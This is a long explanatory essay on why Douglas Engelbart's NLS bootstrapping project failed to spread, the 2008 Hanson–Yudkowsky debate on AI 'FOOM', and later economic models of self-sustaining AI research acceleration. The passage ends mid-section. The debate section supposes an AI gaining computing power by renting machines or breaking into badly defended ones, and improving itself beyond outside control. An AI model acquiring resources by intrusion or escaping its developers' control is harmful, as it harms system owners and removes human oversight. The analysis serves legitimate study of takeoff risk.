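Some of what looked like slow learning was caused by a shortage of good equipment. Engelbart had started with displays when they were very expensive, expecting prices to fall by the time people knew how to use them. ARC's display cost $80,000 in 1968, according to TidBITS. Five years later a display terminal with a mouse and keyset cost $15,000, and the laboratory at Rome had three for its 20 users. Everyone else shared twelve portable terminals that printed on paper. People lost their place in documents on these terminals because they could not easily see the surrounding text. Bair thought many of his findings would have been more favorable if every user had had a display. He also reported that the most serious complaint throughout the study was that people often could not get onto the system, at first because there were too few terminals and phone lines, and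 throughout because it kept crashing.

To bring the cost down, ARC's engineers built a small box around Intel's first microprocessor that let users plug a mouse and keyset into an ordinary commercial terminal. They then gave up their own fast displays and worked on the same slower equipment as their customers. Prices eventually fell, but this helped a rival design, the personal computer. In Engelbart and Lehtman's view, it was partly a reaction against overloaded shared machines, and it "turned its back" on the tools for working in groups. Cost is a good explanation of why so few people used NLS in 1973, but a poor one of why it was fading away in the late 1980s, when displays were common.

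### Habits and organizations

Engelbart put more weight on the way people work. He and Lehtman distinguished the "tool system" from the "human system", meaning skills, methods, customs, training and the structure of organizations. Each has to suit the other, so a new tool achieves little in an office that otherwise stays the same. Engelbart held this view for decades. *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems* (1978) warned that the new technology would also affect training and who reported to whom. *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992) predicted "massive changes" that would be daunting to carry out.

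The reactions of users at Rome give his explanation some support. Several thought that typing was beneath them. One said "I wasn't hired as a typist", and another asked what the secretaries would do. Bair concluded that the greatest obstacle to the technology was "natural human intransigence".

His own evidence is more mixed. The head of the section kept a shared file of instructions, deadlines and meetings, which his staff read and added replies to. Almost all of them rated file sharing an effective way to keep informed, including people who had never learned to send a message. Shared files took little skill to use, and the boss relied on them. A senior manager also once arranged a conference speaker directly with the section head, skipping the manager between them. These habits changed within seven months, so inertia seems to have depended a good deal on what managers themselves did. Enthusiasm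 was not enough to overcome it, since ARC's own staff had resisted the changes too.

In his 1998 lecture Engelbart applied the argument to whole companies. He divided their work into A, serving customers; B, improving how they do A; and C, improving how they do B. (These are not the activities A1 to A4 of his 1962 plan.) Bootstrapping is an attempt to do C. According to TidBITS, most companies put nearly all their attention into A, a little into B and almost none into C. Competitors also see no reason to cooperate on C, even when they would all benefit. Engelbart's answer was the Bootstrap Alliance, a group of organizations that would share this work. By 1998 its members included IBM, Sun Microsystems and the CIA.

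The neglect of C is hard to interpret. Companies would neglect it if it were valuable but slow to pay off and easy for rivals to copy, or if it didn't pay at all. ARC could have helped settle the question by publishing a measurement of its own return, but it didn't.

### A new picture of the user

Bardini and Friedewald attribute the failure to ARC's beliefs about its users. In their view, a technology passes through several phases on its way from the laboratory to the public, and each phase brings in a different kind of user, whose needs the developers have to work out afresh. What worked in one phase may not work in the next, and a group used to one picture of its users finds it almost impossible to adopt another.

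ARC's own programmers had not needed to be told what NLS was for. The ARPANET researchers were also computer professionals, but they had more varied backgrounds and their own work to do. ARC's staff repeatedly raised these researchers' needs in their 1972 meetings, but the laboratory kept concentrating on improving NLS. Watson came close to admitting this in his 1973 memo on the NIC.

The 1968 demonstration is another example. A later colleague of Engelbart's interviewed some of the engineers who had attended and reported in Smithsonian Magazine that they were awestruck but saw nothing related to their jobs. Most programmers at the time used punched cards and worked on calculations such as census tables or missile paths. The engineers were recalling the event at least 18 years later, but their accounts fit what happened next.

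The experience at Rome raises a more specific problem for Engelbart's plan to start with programmers. Programming was a major task for at least a third of the users there, but they did all of it on another computer system. Bair suspected that experience with other systems made NLS harder to learn. Outside ARC, the people Engelbart had thought best suited to augmentation could use NLS for their paperwork but not for their main job, so they were not using it to build better tools, as bootstrapping required.

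One weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to apply after the fact, since we can say that the makers of almost any failed product misunderstood the customer. ARC also made some effort to understand its customers. Its staff chose to use the same slow terminals as their customers did, and *Augment's Support of Organizations* (Stone, 1991) identifies three Defense Department organizations that influenced the system's development or tried to.

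Engelbart tried to solve this mainly by sending trainers to other institutions to build "networked improvement communities". ARC hired young women for this who had graduated from Stanford in subjects such as anthropology and sociology. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the ARPANET's funders took the use of trainers as a sign that the system was too hard to use without help. The funders were judging a tool, while Engelbart was trying to change how people worked together, and he thought every organization would need such "change agents" however good the software was.

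### Money and leadership

Christina Engelbart gives a simpler explanation, that the strategy was working and innovation at ARC stopped only when its funding did. She says the funding ended because computing had turned toward office automation, artificial intelligence and the personal computer.

The program ended because it lost its funding. NASA's support had stopped by 1969, which left ARPA and the Air Force as sponsors. But lost funding is probably not the whole reason the gains did not spread, because staff were leaving for PARC and the network's users were avoiding NLS while ARPA was still funding the work. The sponsors may also have lost interest partly because NLS had not spread.

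Engelbart saw early that funding would be a problem. Recalling how he chose his career in 1951, he wrote that crusades lack "a normal source of government or business revenue". NLS may have made his staff better at building tools, but it did not make them better at raising money, so funding remained a bottleneck however much the software improved. SRI was also poorly suited to the project. It had built its budgeting and management around its other laboratories, which Engelbart compared to a "farmers' market" of small, changing projects. He wanted to run one growing system for years, as physicists run an accelerator.

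Others blame Engelbart himself. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he refused to compromise and often ended discussions with "You just don't get it." His critics liked to say that the great champion of collaboration couldn't collaborate. Wallace, the programmer who wrote "Of Mice and Man", thought he had trouble sharing credit. This may help explain why people left, but it is a weaker explanation of why strangers on the network preferred simpler programs. Despite any such faults, Engelbart had kept his sponsors for a decade and recruited a staff that Wallace called "the best people in the industry at that time".

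Engelbart was less certain than his critics about what went wrong. *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop* lists seven parties to what he called the "great collapse", including his staff, SRI's managers, the sponsors and the customers. He was fairly sure that they had held very different ideas of where computing was going, but wrote that he had never understood the dynamics. He also decided that the market isn't at fault when someone tries to sell it something it isn't ready for, which left only himself, "that guy at the head of the list", to blame.

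### NLS as a commercial product

The sale to Tymshare changed several of these conditions. The new owner was a business with its own customers, and ARPA's wishes no longer mattered. Tymshare acquired the commercial rights in 1978 (Engelbart, 1984, *Collaboration Support Provisions in AUGMENT*) and sold the system over its own network as well as the ARPANET. McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, bought Tymshare in 1984, and organizations kept using the system into the late 1980s.

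NLS/Augment never became common, but we don't know how far it fell short. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *About NLS / Augment* gives no number of customers or users, so we can't tell whether people rejected the system at the start or tried it and gave up. The rival explanations differ on this point. Long training would drive people away early, whereas organizations that would not change their habits might buy the system and use it as a typewriter, as many users at Rome did.

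In the mid-1990s the Pentagon's research agency paid for a new interface with windows and drop-down menus, which let people who didn't know the system explore its archives. The web was taking over by then, so the interface came too late to show whether an easier NLS would have spread. The Institute's staff kept using the old system until 2011.

### One laboratory, and the people who left it

ARC had a difficult system, expensive equipment, customers with other priorities, nervous sponsors and a stubborn director, all in the same few years. Any one of these might have been enough to stop NLS from spreading, so we can't tell from the outcome how much each contributed.

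To separate these explanations, we would need cases in which one condition changed and the others stayed the same. Rome is the closest case, because Bair had a comparison group of colleagues who did not use NLS. But he compared the groups' attitudes and communication, not how much work they got done. Over five days, the users had fewer face-to-face conversations and a wider range of contacts. A questionnaire found that using the system had no significant effect on attitudes toward the technology. Bair concluded that the questionnaire was at fault, which is possible with groups this small, but he might have been less ready to doubt it if it had shown an effect.

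ARC's record does at least show that a tool can suit its makers for years without spreading to anyone else's daily work.

Much of what ARC invented did spread, through the people who left. When Irby introduced a talk by Engelbart, he traced the mouse, multiple windows and the mixing of text with graphics to Engelbart's group. He and four other former members worked at PARC on a personal workstation that used these ideas. Bob Belleville, who had written graphics software for NLS, worked on the hardware of Xerox's Star computer and then managed the Macintosh project at Apple. Apple's executives had seen PARC's work in 1979, when Xerox let them tour PARC in return for the right to buy Apple shares.

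The parts of Engelbart's system that spread were mostly those that one person could use alone after a few minutes' practice. The keyset took more practice, and the Journal needed a whole group to adopt it together. Van Dam complained in 2008 that computing had broken up into "silos", separate programs that could exchange little more than pictures, and that links on the web did less than those in older systems. In 2006, Engelbart told the colleague who wrote the Smithsonian Magazine article that "about 2.8 percent" of his vision had come true.

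The strategy seems to have spread less than the tools did. Microsoft's staff had to use the company's own products, which they called "eating our own dog food", and this practice is the first step in bootstrapping. But as far as TidBITS could see in 1998, companies that made productivity software seldom used it any more productively than their customers did.

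## The 2008 debate over whether Engelbart's loop could have taken off

Most explanations of ARC's troubles are about outsiders who did not adopt its system. They leave open whether the loop could have taken off inside the laboratory if Engelbart had kept everything to himself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

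Hanson and Yudkowsky were mainly debating AI, and Hanson used Engelbart as a test case. Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else around, which he called "FOOM". Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 percent.

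### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began by saying that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can run in a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the tools can improve together very quickly, which Hanson called a storm. Such storms usually run out soon. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

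Hanson then asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another, and it plans to spend millions using them to improve each other. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements for its own tool developers. It will stop only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had that chance.

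The next day he named Engelbart as "the person I know who came closest to enacting such a UberTool plan". Engelbart had seen early that computer tools were especially well suited to improving one another. He also knew a lot about what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. His team therefore had a better chance than most small groups of pulling ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools.

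In fact, Hanson wrote, the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, and doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of tool builders and users. Hanson ended by asking why anyone should believe that a small team of AIs could improve itself and take over the world if the UberTool story was not believable.

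ARC is an imperfect stand-in for UberTool. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. Engelbart also planned from the start to pass on his products and volunteered to serve a network of outsiders, so his laboratory never tested whether secrecy would have helped. Hanson's statement about ARC's productivity is an inference, since ARC published no measurement of its own speed. It is fair to infer that the team did not become ten times faster, because somebody would surely have noticed, but that doesn't rule out a gain of 30 percent.

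### Hidden labor

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the comparison was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took it more seriously after reading the opening of Engelbart's 1962 report, because a system that makes its users smarter is a better candidate for UberTool than a pointing device. Most of his reply is in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", where he agreed with Hanson that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but for reasons he thought would not apply to an AI.

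Yudkowsky's main reason was that people can observe only a small part of their own thinking. They notice the words and symbols they use, but not the brain processes that let them picture an apple upside down or come up with a good argument, and these processes account for most of thinking. He argued that early AI researchers had programmed the visible part and expected intelligence to follow, and that Engelbart made the same mistake in trying to help people think.

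Yudkowsky used writing as his example. Suppose Engelbart expects a 20 percent improvement from a system that lets people cut and paste text, but he has overestimated tenfold how much of the mental labor goes into dealing with the typewriter. The actual improvement is then 2 percent. The rest of the labor is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and the system can't rewrite the parts of the brain that do this.

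For bootstrapping, a gain matters only as far as it helps people invent the next tool. A person might look 20 percent more productive while getting only 2 percent better at inventing tools. In that case, closure is low and k is far below 1.

Yudkowsky made up these figures to illustrate his argument. The Air Force study at Rome partly fits that argument, since users were more likely to report saving time than doing better work. But most of them had learned only a fraction of the system, so their reports are weak evidence about what it could do for an expert.

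Engelbart had already given a kind of answer in his 1963 paper, where he described how a writer who can easily rearrange drafts also starts to plan differently. Yudkowsky's own post contains an example of a change for the worse. A science-fiction author told Yudkowsky that he had gone back to the typewriter because the word processor made revising too easy, and he polished so much that writing stopped being fun. A calculation that counts only the minutes spent fighting the typewriter would leave out such changes in how people write, good or bad.

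Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had pictured everyone using computers the way Engelbart would. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in the Windows Vista shutdown menu, and after more than a year they had produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. Designers as good as Engelbart are rare, and Yudkowsky wrote that no software yet developed could turn an average user into one. He thought that would probably require rewiring the brain directly.

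### The compiler that improves itself once

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program faster. Programmers can write an optimizing compiler in the language it compiles and then run it on itself. The resulting compiler runs faster but still uses the same methods, so running it on itself again makes it no faster.

Yudkowsky noticed an exception: a compiler might have so many possible improvements to search through that it usually runs out of time. If the first round makes it 20 percent faster, it can find more improvements in the second. On his simplified assumptions, it is 24 percent faster than the original after the second round and 24.8 percent faster after the third, and it never gets past 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

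Yudkowsky used the compiler to answer Hanson, who had asked whether he really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Hanson had added, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky replied that he had meant 10 percent as a generous guess at how much smarter computers make people. He argued that even a 50 percent rise in office productivity would not matter much here unless it led to tools that raised productivity again.

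Hanson's question was a good one, because 10 percent looks low for building software. Engelbart guessed that the link to Utah had made rewriting NLS about three times as fast. His guess was more about the network than about NLS, but it concerned the kind of work that feeds back into the loop.

Comparing ARC to the compiler is also harsh, because the compiler applies a fixed set of methods, while ARC's staff thought of new ones between rounds, such as dividing the screen into windows. ARC was more like a compiler whose programmers add a few ideas before each run. Such a process can continue past the first round, but only as fast as the programmers can think of ideas.

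### One percent of the progress

Yudkowsky argued that even a large gain in thinking would not have been enough, because ARC produced very little of the technology it used. He imagined a group that creates 1 percent of the progress it relies on and gets the rest from outside. If a private tool makes the group 50 percent more productive, the progress available to it rises by only 0.5 percent. He thought nobody would notice so small a gain, since companies and universities routinely put up obstacles that reduce their scientists' potential by more than 10 percent.

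This argument fits the history of ARC better than his others, because the laboratory bought its computers and other groups built most of the network it worked on. It also doesn't depend on a theory of the mind, because even if NLS had doubled the intelligence of everyone at ARC, they would still have had to wait for somebody else to make a cheaper display.

But it explains only why ARC could not get far ahead of everyone else, which Engelbart wasn't trying to do. When many groups share their tools, one group's gain can speed up the others, and the loop can run through the whole industry. Yudkowsky accepted that something like this had happened. He wrote that computer mice "did take over the world" in a broad, slow cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth.

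The laboratory couldn't do all the work itself because hardware and software took too much human labor, and no one-time investment could automate it. Yudkowsky thought that a team with a 50 percent advantage that led to further gains of 10 percent and then 1 percent would still lose to an outside world with a thousand times as many people. He didn't think it would have helped Engelbart to make his own chips and generate his own electricity, because using computers to build computers gave too weak an advantage to keep k above 1. It would be different, he wrote, if the tool "was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the work that outsiders do.

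### What an AI could change

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that Engelbart's IQ had risen by one point each time he clicked his mouse. Yudkowsky expected an AI to have roughly this advantage. Suppose its programmers ask it to improve a method for storing and retrieving memories that it also uses itself. It can install the new method and have a better memory for every later task, including the search for further improvements. People have invented writing and science, but with brains that stayed much the same for ten thousand years.

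An AI might also speed up by getting more computers, perhaps by renting them or breaking into badly defended ones. Yudkowsky thought that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, which would still be a large gain. With such feedback, he expected growth either to die out or to explode, because smooth growth would require gains to shrink at exactly the right rate.

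Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of a feedback loop by giving engineers at the chip maker Intel much older or much newer computers and seeing how the pace of chip development changed. He guessed that it would hardly change, with chips doubling in power every 17 or 19 months instead of every 18. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, six further doublings would make them work 64 times as fast. Hanson pointed out that a chip expert, Jed Harris, seemed to disagree about Intel.

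Yudkowsky knew from the example of Eurisko that a program can modify itself and still not take off. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko in the 1980s to solve problems with rules of thumb, and it could change its rules, including those for changing other rules. It became champion of a war game about space fleets without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to more improvements, and Lenat couldn't push it any further. Yudkowsky's explanation was that Eurisko was not capable enough to search for new ideas efficiently. To take off, an AI would therefore have to be capable enough as well as able to modify itself, and Engelbart's history doesn't indicate how capable it would have to be.

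### Hanson's doubts

Hanson thought the growth that Yudkowsky predicted was far faster than any in the historical record. He estimated that an AI would have to become about 20 orders of magnitude more capable, some 60 doublings, in roughly a week. But he also guessed, from earlier jumps in growth such as the arrival of farming and industry, that the next one could produce an economy that doubled every week to month, after a transition of a few years at most.

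Yudkowsky replied that 20 orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either. He expected it to take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and later said that an explosion lasting two years would support his argument just as well. The two were now closer on speed but still disagreed about whether one project could leave all the others behind.

Hanson also distrusted the reasoning behind the explosion. A theorist who models only two things that speed each other up can easily get infinite growth. In a real economy, dozens of factors affect one another, some slow the rest down, and the usual result is steady exponential growth.

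Hanson's point about small insights applied to AI as much as to NLS. He distinguished a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many details it has learned. Twenty deep insights into architecture, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. He saw little sign that AI research was producing such a series of insights, and he thought existing systems had far too little content. He therefore admired Cyc, Lenat's later project to build a huge store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless. He believed that intelligence was mostly architecture and that a few deep insights might supply it.

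Hanson's last doubt was about self-sufficiency. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he argued that futurists tend to picture space colonies, factories and AI projects as largely independent of everyone else. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far ahead of them. If AI developers used common standards and shared content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the others.

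This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about the group that makes 1 percent of its progress itself. The two men agreed that such a group can't advance faster than its suppliers, but disagreed about whether an AI would need suppliers. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned. As evidence, he noted that AI programmers in 2008 almost never imported knowledge that another program had already processed.

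### What Engelbart's case can decide

Neither man had studied ARC closely. Yudkowsky admitted to "reading heavily between the lines of one single paper", and Hanson described the laboratory's achievements partly by quoting Wikipedia. Yudkowsky's claim that Engelbart thought most intelligence lay in visible symbols is therefore a guess. The 1962 plan also covered working methods and training. The point about hidden labor could still be right, since tools may not help with the hidden part of thinking, whatever their inventor believed.

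Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky discussed the loss of staff to Xerox, and Hanson mentioned the loss of funding only in passing. But a laboratory without money stops improving its tools whatever its k was, so we can't infer from ARC's outcome that k was below 1, although both men's arguments make that likely.

We also can't tell from this case whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about AI. ARC was a small team without the large community of tool builders that Hanson thought it needed. Its members also couldn't redesign their own brains, the obstacle Yudkowsky emphasized. So both would have predicted that ARC would not take over the world. Yudkowsky described this kind of problem elsewhere in the debate, writing that more than one theory can fit the same history.

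To tell Hanson's and Yudkowsky's theories apart, we would need a small group that could improve its own thinking but still relied on outsiders for most of its technology. Hanson would expect the group to stay close to its rivals, while Yudkowsky would expect it to pull ahead if it could do enough of the work itself.

### How the assumptions have held up

The debate is hard to score in hindsight because both men made many loosely worded predictions. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their records, complained that it interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have agreed with. But some of the two men's assumptions are specific enough to check.

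Hanson guessed that computer copies of human brains would arrive before hand-coded AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this looks less likely now, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He seems to have been badly wrong about this, since today's language models get most of their knowledge from enormous amounts of ordinary text. But he was right that AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. Language models get that knowledge from the text, so nobody had to enter it by hand, as people did at Cyc.

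Yudkowsky did better on generality. He doubted that an AI could replace a person in a job like biological research without also being able to learn many other jobs, and the leading systems are general. But he rejected neural networks, which all of these systems use, and he was wrong about sharing. So far the field looks more like Hanson's picture. Developers routinely start from a model that someone else has trained and released, and several companies have stayed fairly close to one another in capability. They also depend on outside chip makers, much as ARC did.

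Yudkowsky also wrote that it would count against his view "to some degree" if researchers, rather than the AI, pushed a system fairly smoothly up to average human ability. Much of the progress since 2008 has happened this way. But he expected the explosion only once an AI could do AI research itself, so progress before that point is weak evidence for or against his central claim.

The assumption about hidden labor has changed most since Engelbart's time. NLS could move a paragraph, but a person had to think of it. A language model can write the paragraph, suggest its argument and find a flaw in that argument, so a tool can now do some of the work that Yudkowsky said no text editor could help with. Any work that people still do at their old speed remains a bottleneck.

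## Models of when improvement sustains itself

Two short formulas show when an improvement loop can grow beyond its first gain and how much a bottleneck limits it. Models published in 2025 and 2026 add the rising difficulty of research, the supply of computing power and the length of each round. Their conditions for self-sustaining progress are largely the same, but nobody has yet measured everything needed to tell whether AI research meets them.

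### Loop gain and bottlenecks

Suppose a new tool brings a gain of 10 percent and the loop gain k is 0.2. The first gain makes possible a second one of 2 percent, which makes possible a third of 0.4 percent, and so on. For a first gain g, the total is

g + gk + gk² + gk³ + … = g / (1 − k)

which here is 10 / 0.8, or 12.5 percent. Yudkowsky's compiler followed the same sum with a first gain of 20 percent. The formula works only for k below 1. If k is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 percent and the sum has no limit. If k is 1.2, the total after ten rounds is about 260 percent and each round adds more than the last.

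It takes many rounds to tell whether a loop's k is above or below 1. If the first round brings a gain of 10 percent, the total gain after three rounds is 27 percent if k is 0.9 and 33 percent if k is 1.1. After thirty rounds, the totals are 96 percent and about 1,640 percent.

A bottleneck makes k fall as the loop proceeds. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

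times as fast, a result that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. With f = 0.9 and s = 10, the work goes about 5.3 times as fast. It can never go more than 10 times as fast, because a tenth of it still takes as long as before.

Suppose AI does nine weeks of work in a ten-week research cycle and people spend the other week reviewing the results. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the cycle takes 1.9 weeks. If it becomes a hundred times as fast, the cycle takes 1.09 weeks, and review takes up more than nine-tenths of that time. Doubling the AI's speed again would then save less than two working hours, while halving the review time would save half a week. Making the AI 10 percent faster speeds up the original cycle by almost 9 percent, but it speeds up the 1.09-week cycle by less than 1 percent.

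The first of two ways around this limit is to do extra work on the fast steps, which might partly make up for the slow one. Jones (2025), an economist who modeled AI's effect on different research fields, treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity from the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes a similar quantity. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times the original speed if nothing can make up for the human step, but about 370 times under Tadepalli's main assumption about how much other work can make up for it. He took that assumption from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about AI laboratories.

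The other way is to keep shrinking the human share. Tadepalli estimates that share from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. He calculates that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. Some human work always remains in his model, but the loop can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough.

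### Why each improvement costs more than the last

Economists have found that ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known study, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), as showing that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more research labor to keep progress at the same rate. AI research also has easy gains that run out. For example, a laboratory can remove the duplicated text from its training data only once. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but so far picks only the low-hanging fruit.

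The usual equation for this, from the economics of growth, is

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If the staff stays the same size, the growth rate therefore falls as the software improves.

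If AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. When E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up over time if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the return to research effort, r. In a fully automated loop, r is the equivalent of k, because each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of software quality, and so r further doublings of effort.

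Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though the 90 percent interval extends below 1 in two of them. Using the average values, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

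The average value of λ in that calculation is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is odd, because economists normally assume λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years, so this problem alone doesn't change the result much. A bigger concern is that all the estimates come from a period when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power, in which case r is lower. But r could also be higher, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

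Tadepalli splits r into two returns, because many copies of a mediocre researcher may never match an excellent one. One return is for efficiency, the amount of work a given computer can do on tasks that AI already performs. The other is for capability, the share of tasks that AI can perform. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves, progress is still limited by how fast people do the tasks AI can't, and if AI just becomes able to do more tasks, the same computers have to be spread over all of them.

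Tadepalli's main estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Even if nothing could substitute for the tasks humans do, the capability return would still be about 1.35 on his other figures. The efficiency return could easily be below 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

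### A model with three links

Most AI research still involves people, so a model that begins with full automation can't show how strong the feedback loop is now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models partial automation. It avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full autonomy, according to a note on the paper by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs two of the paper's authors. The paper instead analyzes "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

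They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength, which is k. The loop has three links:

- **From research effort to better algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. So have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. The ratio of the growth rates is therefore about 1.
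- **From better algorithms to more capable AI.** The authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
- **From more capable AI to research effort.** The authors have "almost no evidence" on this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

The product exceeds 1 only if each point on the index adds about 15 percent to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

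Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. This comes to 9 percent a point over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025. The implied k is about 0.56, so the loop would not sustain itself. The feedback would still eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, by the first formula (1 / (1 − 0.56)).

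Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make k lower. They also think each point now adds more than it used to, so the 9 percent average may hide a recent rise. The first link is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

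In the model, acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose a system's computation is the sum of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. The other becomes a bottleneck, as in the review example. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress could speed up in programming and mathematics while other abilities lag. Alignment research could be among the areas that fall behind, because it includes many tasks that are hard to supervise.

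More capable AI also earns money, which pays for more computers and data. This loop is slower than the first but adds to it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both loops together. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

### Whether research labor can replace computing power

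AI researchers test ideas by running experiments that use a lot of computing power. A million automated researchers might be stuck waiting for the same computers, or they might need less computing power because they choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra labor can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage of computing power limits progress.

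In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily computing power can substitute for researchers. They compared the change in the price of computing power relative to researchers' wages with the change in computing power per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so if it is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have moved strongly toward using it.

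The two measures of computing power gave opposite answers. With raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could easily replace it. The
second measure was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, each of which needs more computing power as models grow. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they would reduce the computing power needed for the largest models and for the experiments in the same proportion.

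The data can't show which answer is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The companies did not publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the companies spent on training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

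The main question is how large an experiment must be to show what will work in the largest models. If small tests are reliable, a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers could keep improving its AI without adding computers. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that nobody knows how far such extrapolation holds. Some improvements also help only at large scale, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of computers might find better algorithms and gain little from them.

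### Delay, closure and frontier hardness

How fast a loop runs is a separate question from whether it sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps the two apart with four quantities:

- *Recursive gain* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research.
- *Operational closure* is the fraction of that possible gain that survives testing, approval and training and reaches the next system. It is a narrower idea than the share of steps that benefit from an improvement, although a slow or careless human step lowers both.
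- *Frontier hardness* is how quickly further progress gets more difficult.
- *Delay* is the time before an improvement returns as better research.

The first three determine whether improvements grow or fade:

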